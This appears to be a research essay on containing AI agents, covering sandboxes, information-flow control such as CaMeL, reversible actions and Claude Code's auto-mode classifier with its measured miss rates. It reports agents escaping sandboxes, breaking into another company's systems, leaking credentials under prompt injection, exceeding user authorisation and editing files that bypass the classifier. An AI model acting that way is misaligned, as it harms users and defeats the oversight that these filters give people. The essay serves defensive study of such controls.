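Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has a stronger boundary because most of its users can't judge whether a command is safe. It runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user chooses to share, while passwords and keys stay outside. A company can make a shared folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

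An internal test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows how limiting what an agent can reach can stop harm that a filter based on the user's wishes would miss. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A filter that checks whether an action matches the user's request would not have stopped this, because the request came from the user. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outside address would have prevented the theft regardless of anyone's intent.

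The boundary is software, however, and agents can find flaws in it. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents exploited a vulnerability to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Anthropic's experience, widely used isolation tools have held up well, and the failures have been in components it built itself. Isolation can also hide an agent's activity from the people responsible for it. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

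Someone also has to decide what access a task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that with an agent there is no developer to set the permissions, only a user who describes a task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that the agent's plan is often incomplete when the user grants access. An agent preparing a report from confidential records might process them locally or send them to an online service, which would disclose them to another company. Access broad enough for every plan the agent might need will usually allow some plans the user would have refused. Permissions can also go out of date, for instance if a message is still waiting in a queue when its recipient changes jobs.

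### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, such as "confidential" or "from an unknown sender", and copies them to everything derived from that data. A filter can then use the labels to decide which data may go where. This is more selective than a ban on sending anything after reading a file, which would make an email assistant useless. In agents, information-flow control has so far mainly been used to defend against prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

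The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a meeting reminder using the address in the user's last email. One language model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address, and sends the reminder. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it has no tools. Instructions hidden in the email therefore can't add a step to the program.

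They could still trick the second model into returning an attacker's address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a special interpreter that records where every value came from. Since the address came from an email, the interpreter sends the reminder only if the address is already on a trusted list or the user approves it. Neither check requires predicting the reminder's effects. But users have to write and maintain the rules about who may receive what, which Willison considers a serious burden.

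The design also reduces the number of tasks agents complete. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to several others. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules about recipients, so those rules did not cause the drop. Most failures occurred because the agent has to commit to a program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that the task needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if its program already provides for it.

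In return, the average success rate of prompt injections on another set of tasks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In the attacks that still worked, one agent had copied text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, which then trusted the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by making agents pass such text separately, marked as data.

*SecureClaw* (2026), the paper on a competing system, reports a less favourable comparison. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for this test, so the result may understate what CaMeL can do.

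Schneider's limits apply to monitors that see only the steps taken so far, but a fixed program lets a checker examine every possible path before the program starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds such a checker to CaMeL. It can enforce the rule that an agent must eventually close or escalate every incident ticket it opens, which no step-by-step monitor can guarantee. If some path leaves a ticket open, the checker returns that path and the model tries to repair its program. The check covers only what the program does with the ticket, not whether the incident is over.

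Planning everything in advance is much harder for agents that operate a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write branches for every screen it might encounter, such as a web page with a cookie banner. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for tasks with ordinary tools. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs, their system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models. Rules about data are also harder to apply to agents that operate a screen. A tool for sending email always does the same thing, but a click at a given point could log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is displayed. A filter has to interpret the screen before it can classify the click.

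Limits can reduce an agent's performance much less if they restrict only secrets and leave the agent free to react to ordinary data. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write their actions in a restricted version of the programming language Scala. Its compiler rejects any program that could pass secret data to the network, to an unprotected file or back to the agent. No secrets leaked in 131 trials with each of two models. Without the protection, secrets leaked in 2 trials with one model and 11 with the other. On standard benchmarks, the agents' scores ranged from 1.7 points lower to 3.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calls. But someone has to mark the secret files in advance, and the compiler can't check what an outside command does once the agent has started it. The method also doesn't try to catch wrong results, so an agent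 could still enter the wrong figures in the accounts.

Labels also tend to spread. Once an agent has read one confidential record, everything it produces afterwards may count as confidential, and the filter blocks more and more harmless steps. When Gregory and colleagues simulated thousands of tasks shared among several agents, letting the agents communicate directly and giving only a few of them the sensitive tools slowed the spread. But labels spread even with an ideal arrangement of agents, so someone has to decide when to remove one. For example, the total of a department's salaries may be safe to publish if it has fifty employees, but not if it has two. That decision depends on what other people could work out from the number, which the label doesn't show.

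Some tasks can't be done with a strict separation between instructions and data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) found that many banking tasks in a standard benchmark require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) likewise concludes that certain kinds of task require weaker defences, though its method forces developers to state each exception.

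### Keeping actions reversible

Nora Ammann's proposal to allow a deletion only if the system keeps a copy is another form of containment. It also makes the accuracy of the filter's predictions less important. In the folder example, where a wrongful block wasted five minutes, the threshold for blocking was only 0.2%. If the system instead moves the folder to separate storage, from which anyone can restore it in ten minutes, the threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 10), or about 33%. The filter's 15% risk estimate, which was far above the old threshold, is below the new one, and allowing the deletion would still be right if the true risk were 10% or 20%.

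This works only when restoring the folder repairs the harm. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a complete record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the folder synchronises with a client's computer, the firm may need the client's help to restore the copy there.

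Restoring a file can also cause harm. If a colleague edits it after the agent does, putting back the old version erases the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested a safer method that merges the saved version with later edits. It preserved the colleague's changes when they were in a separate paragraph, and left the file for someone to sort out when the edits overlapped.

They also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes by how reversible their effects are. Of these, 333 change nothing and 115 are in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. The labels are drafts, and even people who know the system well are uncertain about them. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as less reversible than the draft had.

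*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent's context can always be restored to an earlier point, but a change to the outside world can be undone only if some action reverses it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that the ability to reverse external effects such as payments was very rare. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the earlier state before every destructive action, but acknowledges that this does not help with sent emails or published messages. It recommends that a person approve irreversible actions that affect outside systems.

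### Everything an approved domain allows

Claude Cowork can connect only to an allowlist of approved internet domains. The list has to include Anthropic's own service, because the product doesn't work without it. An outside party showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to a stranger's account on that service. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

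The filter enforced its rule correctly, but its designers had not foreseen everything the rule allowed. Anthropic had thought of the list of approved domains as the places an agent may connect to. It concluded that approving a domain grants the agent every function it can reach there, which in this case included uploading files to any account. The filter now also checks whose account a request uses and rejects requests that don't belong to the user's session.

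Containment therefore still requires prediction, but the designer makes the predictions beforehand and about whole classes of action. This is easier because the designer can take weeks over a decision, consult experts, assume the worst and correct the rule after an incident. Since a simple program can then enforce the rule, the filter doesn't need two of the four requirements for alignment: honest reporting by a model and good motivation. Its standard of harm is just a list of what the agent may access. But the designer needs enough world knowledge to work out what each permission makes possible, and this can change. Anthropic warns that an online tool may start behaving differently at any time after someone has approved it.

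### Tasks for which containment is enough

Some tasks are useful only because of their effects outside the sandbox. Suppose a firm wants an agent to email its customers about a price change. A filter can limit the agent to one message per customer, sent to an address in the customer database, with no attachments. This prevents the agent from sending the customer list to a competitor, but it still allows an email with the wrong price. Someone could add a rule that any price in the message must match the catalogue, but that would prevent only one more kind of harm, and someone would have to anticipate that harm first.

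Changes to a live system raise the same problem. A filter can restrict an agent to one column of the firm's price database and cap each change at 10%. If the agent mistakenly raises every price by 9%, the filter will allow it, and customers may pay too much before anyone notices. Removing the agent's write access would prevent this, but the agent could then only suggest new prices.

Containment is enough for a task that meets three conditions. Everything the agent can change must be a copy or fully restorable. The agent must have no way to send data to anyone who shouldn't have it. And its results must take effect only after a person or a reliable test has checked them. Analysing a dataset, converting files, drafting a contract and writing code on a separate branch can all meet these conditions. Even if the agent makes many mistakes or has bad intentions, the worst outcome is some wasted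 time and a result that nobody uses.

The third condition is the hardest to meet for complicated results. A lawyer can read a draft contract before anyone signs it, but someone reviewing thousands of lines of new code has to predict what the code will do on a live system, which is the same kind of prediction an outcome rule requires. Containment gives the reviewer more time and a finished product to examine, but the reviewer still has to make that prediction.

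The disk-space task would nearly meet all three conditions if the firm let the agent move old folders to cheaper storage but not permanently delete anything. Backups and legal holds would then no longer matter, but the firm would still have to accept the risk to the invoice run or have something else check for it.

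## The view that a learned filter only has to beat human review

Containment can't settle whether an agent should publish code or change a live database, so someone or something still has to check such actions. Until recently, this was usually a person clicking "approve" or "deny". Supporters of learned filters, which use a trained model to judge each action, compare them with that person rather than with a perfect filter. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic filter will miss something. But a filter that misses less than people do, without blocking too much useful work, makes agents safer even though nobody has solved alignment.

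Let m be a check's false negative rate and N the number of harmful actions that the agent proposes. Replacing people with a filter reduces the number of harmful actions that take effect if

m(filter) × N(filter) < m(people) × N(people)

N can differ between the two because an agent that nobody interrupts runs for longer and proposes more actions.

Most of the evidence comes from auto mode, the learned filter in Claude Code. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default on its individual and team plans in August.

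### Why people approve dangerous commands

Reviewers miss a lot because constant prompts wear down their attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026. Most commands are harmless, so even an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they do read some requests carefully.

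Many users have also switched off most of the prompts. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed every shell command. Another 43% had a rule that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. For these users m(people) is close to 100%, and almost any filter would be an improvement.

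Experts also defer to agents on larger decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts accepted that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the trial measured deference rather than missed harm. Still, it suggests that a person's approval often adds little independent judgement.

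### How auto mode decides

In the version that Anthropic described in March, an allowlist lets through tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Users can add narrow rules, for instance to let a code formatter run every time. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the filter.

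The agent may also edit files inside the project folder without any check. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits through version control.

Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to a classifier, a Claude model that runs separately from the agent. The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only "block" or "allow", without reasoning, and it is instructed to block when in doubt. If it answers "allow", the action goes ahead. If it answers "block", a second stage reasons step by step about the same material and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the rest.

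Auto mode gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and tool results, so that instructions hidden in a web page or file can't reach the classifier. Anthropic found that adding this material made the classifier worse at judging a set of real harmful actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

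Withholding tool results from the classifier also hides useful facts. Suppose the agent on the office server opens the backup log, finds a copy of `/srv/projects/2019` listed there and proposes to delete the original folder. The classifier doesn't receive the contents of the log, so it can't use them to lower its estimate of the risk.

The classifier's instructions contain more than 20 default rules about what to block, including irreversible deletions, sending internal data outside the company and skipping a required review. The classifier checks the action against these rules and a few listed exceptions, then checks whether the user authorised it. The instructions define authorisation strictly, so the question "can we fix this?" does not count as permission to fix anything.

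After a refusal, the agent is told to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, a run with no user to ask ended at that point. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, such a run now continues, but the action stays blocked.

The agent also used to receive the reason for each refusal. In most sessions it now receives only a fixed message, because the classifier gives each action a severity score and doesn't write an explanation, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* notes.

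### The first measurements

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job whose name looked like the closest match. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside the company.

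| Version tested | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. If nearly all the 10,000 real calls were harmless, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 of them, and the two stages together would wrongly block about 40. But the second stage also reverses some correct blocks, so the miss rate for overeager actions more than doubles.

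The 17% represents about nine of 52 actions, so it is imprecise. One standard measure of the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. With p for the observed share, n for the number of cases and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The filter missed nine of 52 harmful actions. With so few cases, the interval for its true miss rate is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

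The interval covers only chance variation, not bias from how Anthropic chose the 52 actions. Each came from a session in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage, so the filter may do worse on new cases.

A 17% miss rate still matters even with a limit of three blocks in a row. If misses were independent, an agent that made three harmful attempts would get at least one past the filter about 43% of the time, though the instruction not to work around blocks presumably helps.

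Anthropic judged that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched off all the checks, but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### A direct comparison with people

To find out how carefully people review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran even if they did. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

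The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the filter stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Filter allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the filter did. At these rates, more harmful actions would take effect under the filter than under human review only if the agent proposed nearly eight times as many of them. Anthropic reports that company users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which is far less than an eightfold increase, though that figure doesn't directly measure harmful proposals.

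Keeping the testers as a second check would have added little. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the filter allowed, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also became less careful, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's rate stayed the same.

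The study's testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have harmed them. However, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. More importantly, the commands were clearly dangerous, so the study mainly tested whether people were paying attention. It provides little evidence about unclear cases, where a user's knowledge of what they meant would be most useful.

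Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that the filter still let through 11% of the commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

The study also covers only one kind of human review, in which a person has to answer a constant stream of prompts. The higher catch rate early in a session and the frequent rejection of plans suggest that people do better when they get fewer requests. A filter could therefore beat today's approvals and still do worse than a person who reviews only the few most consequential steps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live production systems.

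### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. One measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

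Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual sessions also had a higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers people's own projects and real damage. But nobody randomly assigned users to a mode. Developers may prefer manual approval for their riskiest work, for example, so those sessions would contain more harm even if both checks were equally good.

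The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then look slightly worse. Anthropic's post doesn't give the flagging rates, so the result supports the tester study but doesn't settle which mode prevents more harm overall.

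### What happens when the request is vague

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test that focused on unclear permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the exact target, the extent of the action or the level of risk is not. The requests cover four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out old build files.

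Claude Code, running the March version of auto mode, took 253 actions that changed something. The filter missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones, with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the overall counts and explains that a Claude model judged which actions were unsafe, with people checking its verdicts. Combining these counts with the published rates gives the following breakdown:

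| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, missed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Never reached it | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The 93 actions that never reached the classifier were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the system's state. This was especially common in the build-file cleanup task, where the filter missed 92.9% of unsafe actions. These edits bypassed the check, much like moving a folder into `/tmp` to delete it there, although the agent may not have been trying to avoid the filter.

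File edits, which the classifier did not check, account for 51 of the 115 misses (44%), but they explain a smaller share of the difference between the 81% miss rate here and the 17% that Anthropic reported. If the classifier had checked those edits and caught unsafe ones as often as it caught other unsafe actions, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%, only about 11 of the 64 percentage points lower. Even if it had caught every unsafe edit, the miss rate would have been 45%.

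Most of the difference therefore probably comes from the vague requests. On these requests, the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions that reached it and 32% of the safe ones, which is no better than chance. It did respond to some signs of danger, missing 94.4% of unsafe actions on single objects but 77.6% of those on broad groups. However, it also blocked more safe actions in settings that looked riskier, 34.8% compared with 9.2%.

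Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. Neither their 81% nor the 89% catch rate for clearly dangerous commands estimates the miss rate in ordinary work. The test measured auto mode, not people. A user who read the prompt might do much better on these cases, because they know which branches or jobs the request was about, but a user who approved it out of habit would do no better than the filter.

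### Seeing the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

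In these misses, the classifier had enough knowledge of the world. It was already right about what a force-push does, so it would not have helped to improve the kind of foresight emphasized in the argument that reliable filters presuppose alignment. The filter still had to predict whether the user would agree to the action if asked.

This finding concerns the standard of harm more than world knowledge, two of the four requirements for alignment, because the same force-push can be harmful or correct depending on what the user wanted. It therefore weakens the claim that foresight is always the main obstacle. But judging what people want is one of the harder parts of alignment, so the finding doesn't show that a filter can avoid those parts. Unlike an agent that must act on its own judgement, a filter can ask the user, though too many questions bring back approval fatigue.

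The finding also rests on a small and selective sample. There were only about nine misses in the set of real overeager actions, so a majority may be as few as five or six cases. The set also includes only actions that someone objected to, so it favours dangers a person could recognise and probably under-represents failures of foresight. For example, if an agent deleted a folder and an invoice run failed three weeks later, nobody would have had a reason to flag the deletion at the time.

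A later study found many such failures. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. The user has clearly consented to running the tool, but the command doesn't reveal what the tool will do. The researchers ran auto mode's rules and two-stage check with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so their results apply to the design and not to Anthropic's own models. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks.

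Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the same OpenAI model a report of what changed. Harm fell to 6.9%, and the system blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins. On a broader benchmark, where the harm was not always hidden in a tool, harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. Whether the main difficulty is predicting what a command will do or judging what the user has permitted therefore depends on the cases. Anthropic's examples mostly contain visible dangers and unclear permission, while Wu and colleagues tested clear requests with hidden effects.

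Agents also have trouble with unclear permission. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 2,208 versions of 69 tasks, with no filter. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Vague descriptions of the target caused most of the errors about which object to change. Signs that a mistake would affect other people or be irreversible did little to stop the agents from acting.

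*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which studies agents that take extra steps on harmless requests, likewise treats the problem as one of authorisation. Users seldom list everything that is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. When the researchers removed that statement, the rate of such actions rose to 17.1%. A user can thus state in one sentence what neither the agent nor the filter can reliably infer.

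### Giving the filter more facts

Later versions of auto mode address both problems. Claude Code now checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and tells the classifier what it finds. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted. In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made such changes. Anthropic warns that these figures don't estimate the miss rate in real use, because the attacks were artificial and unusually malicious. But it credits the improvement mainly to the extra information about the environment, which suggests that the earlier classifier lacked knowledge as well as judgement about consent.

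Companies can add their own facts in ordinary language, including which servers they trust, where they keep sensitive data and which legal requirements apply. A company could write that folders under `/srv/projects` may be subject to a legal hold. This note would show the classifier that a hold is possible, but not whether one covers a particular folder.

When facts are missing, some of the newer rules require specifics instead of relying on a prediction. If an agent proposes to delete whatever folder a variable refers to, and the classifier can't work out which folder that is, it blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the folder.

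The rules on consent have also become more explicit. According to Anthropic, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. A direct and specific request overrides the block on most dangerous actions, but a few prohibitions, such as the one on sending company data to outsiders, apply even if the user asks.

This makes auto mode mainly a check on authorisation. By default it stops the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but a user's request to delete `/srv/projects/2019` by name can override that block, even if the next invoice run depends on the folder. The same user would probably have approved the deletion if asked to review it. Neither of Anthropic's comparisons with human review would count this as a failure, because the tester study used clearly dangerous commands and the study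 of real sessions counted only harm that users had not explicitly requested.

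## How well current models foresee the harm an action will do

To prevent harm that a user has unknowingly approved, such as the failed invoice run, a filter has to predict that harm itself. Critics and supporters of filters disagree about whether models can do this reliably. Several groups have built predictive filters, in which a model forecasts an action's effects before the action runs. They call the more common filters reactive, because those filters judge only whether an action looks safe when the agent proposes it.

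### How SafePred checks an action

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in which an agent has to set up the programming language Python for a project. Nobody has told it to create a virtual environment, a separate copy of Python for one project, so it changes the version the whole computer uses. The project now runs, and a reactive filter would probably allow the change. But package managers and other services that depend on the old version stop working, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the operating system.

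SafePred is a filter for agents that operate a computer's interface. It uses a language model as its world model. Before each action, it gives the model the proposed action, a text description of the screen, the user's task, a set of safety rules, and the agent's recent steps and current plan. Unlike ProbGuard's model, which can't distinguish two actions proposed in the same state, this model assesses the particular action.

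SafePred's model makes two predictions in words. The short-term prediction covers what will change on the screen, such as a window closing or a file being saved. The long-term prediction covers whether the action will move the task forward, create an obstacle that nobody can undo, or depart from what the user asked for. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because errors would build up from one predicted screen to the next.

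The model then compares both predictions with safety rules that a language model extracted beforehand from safety documents. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must serve the user's task. The model lists the rules the action would break, and a simple function converts the list into a risk score. If the score is at or below a threshold, the action runs. Otherwise the model explains the problem and suggests a safer course, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action. For the Python project, a useful suggestion would be to create a virtual environment first.

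In one test, an agent was about to enter the made-up password "password" at an administrator prompt. SafePred predicted that the password could end up exposed in logs or scripts. After receiving this feedback, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the real password.

The filter blocks an action only if the predicted next state breaks one of the rules. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when the rules are vague, the filter can misjudge risk even if it predicts the next state accurately.

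### Large gains, but little evidence on delayed harm

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on an agent built on GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs, SafePred raised the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules from 87% to 99%. On WASP, which plants hostile instructions in web pages, it raised that share from 54.8% to 97.6%. Many filters make agents safer by stopping useful work, but with SafePred the agent completed more tasks. Its completion rate rose from 22% to 35% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP.

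However, forecasting doesn't account for the whole gain. HarmonyGuard, a reactive filter running on the same language model as SafePred, reached 93% on OS-Harm and 92.9% on WASP. WASP also requires little foresight, because a filter only has to notice that the agent has started following someone else's instructions.

The evidence on delayed harm comes from a subset of OS-Harm. Chen and colleagues selected tasks in which an action might, for example, make later problems harder to detect or create a security weakness that isn't visible at once. Their list contains 44 tasks, or 22 tasks in two versions each. The unfiltered agent already kept to the rules in 93.2% of them, which is 41 of 44. Converting the other published percentages into counts gives the following comparison:

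| Filter | Tasks with no rule broken | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 |
| General safety warning in the prompt | 44 | 1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 41 | 3 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |

The count of 11 completed tasks for SafePred corrects an error in the paper, which gives this group the completion rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks, 35%. SafePred completed 35 tasks in total, including 24 of the 56 with short-term risks, which leaves 11 for this group.

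SafePred's safety advantage over no filter is therefore three tasks. If the filter had no effect and each violation were equally likely to occur in either run, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all three occurred in the unfiltered run. A plain warning in the prompt prevented the same three violations, but the agent then finished almost nothing. SafePred's clearest advantage on these tasks is that it kept the agent within the rules without making it give up.

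The tasks also demand less foresight than the Python example. Storing a password in plain text may cause damage months later, but the fault is visible in the action itself, so a filter can catch it with a rule and doesn't need to predict who will steal the password or when. Chen and colleagues say that existing benchmarks mostly check for immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms.

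### Predicting an outcome and recognising it as harmful

Phone agents allow a more direct test of prediction, because the next screen soon shows whether the prediction was right. In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe in words what a tap or swipe will do and then label the action safe or unsafe. Given a screenshot and an action, the model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people and about 50% for guessing.

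The model was less successful at spotting dangerous runs. In a test with 102 unsafe runs and 102 safe ones, it flagged about 81 of the unsafe runs but also about 41 of the safe ones. Yu and colleagues compared it with a model that other researchers had trained from the same base model, but only to predict screens. This training improved the base model's predictions slightly, from 70.2% to 71.4%, but the share of unsafe runs it flagged fell from 63.7% to 51.0%. Better prediction of an action's effects did not by itself make the model better at recognising harm, which suggests that world knowledge and a standard of harm are separate requirements in practice as well as in theory.

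Some harm builds up over several steps that each look routine. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared workspace and later create a public link to the folder. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a small neural network to track this build-up. The network keeps a running numerical summary of the agent's steps, predicts how the proposed action will change it, and scores immediate and accumulating danger separately. Its checks averaged about 25 milliseconds, while SafePred's took more than seven seconds each in the same tests.

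DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs in SafetyDrift, a benchmark of gradually accumulating risk. Lin and colleagues had trained it on other runs from the same benchmark, and the published percentages suggest that the test contained only 27 unsafe runs. On a different benchmark, ASSE-Security, it intervened that early in 34.8% of unsafe runs. It flagged 77.2% of them at some point, and a filter can still prevent harm by blocking the hazardous action itself. But DreamGuard's early warnings depended heavily on training on similar runs, which is a serious weakness in an open environment.

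Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on SafetyDrift. It flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones, which is worse than flagging runs at random. Lin and colleagues developed a competing filter, and they used SafePred to label recorded runs, without the feedback that helps an agent correct itself. Even so, the result is far from 99%, and it suggests that a predictive filter's score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another.

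The most informative experiment on the value of foresight is in JANUS, a method for training a filter to summarise the likely future of an agent's run before judging it. In one scenario, an agent sets up graphics software that needs a particular driver. Much later, it plans to install a newer driver for another task, which would break the graphics setup. A filter can foresee this only if it connects the update with the earlier setup.

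Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, measured how often harmful test cases succeeded on three benchmarks. Without a filter, the average was 43.2%. With their filter, it depended on how much of the run the filter could see:

| Share of the run visible to the filter | Harmful cases that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 25% | 28.0% |
| 50% | 17.5% |
| 75% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 7.2% |

Having the filter write a forecast before judging each step reduced the share of harmful cases that succeeded from 12.3% to 7.2%. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the forecast with a summary of what really happened next, which no filter could have in normal use, the share fell only to 5.2%. Better forecasts could therefore have prevented little more than a quarter of the remaining failures. In the rest, the harmful case succeeded even though the filter had a correct description of what would happen.

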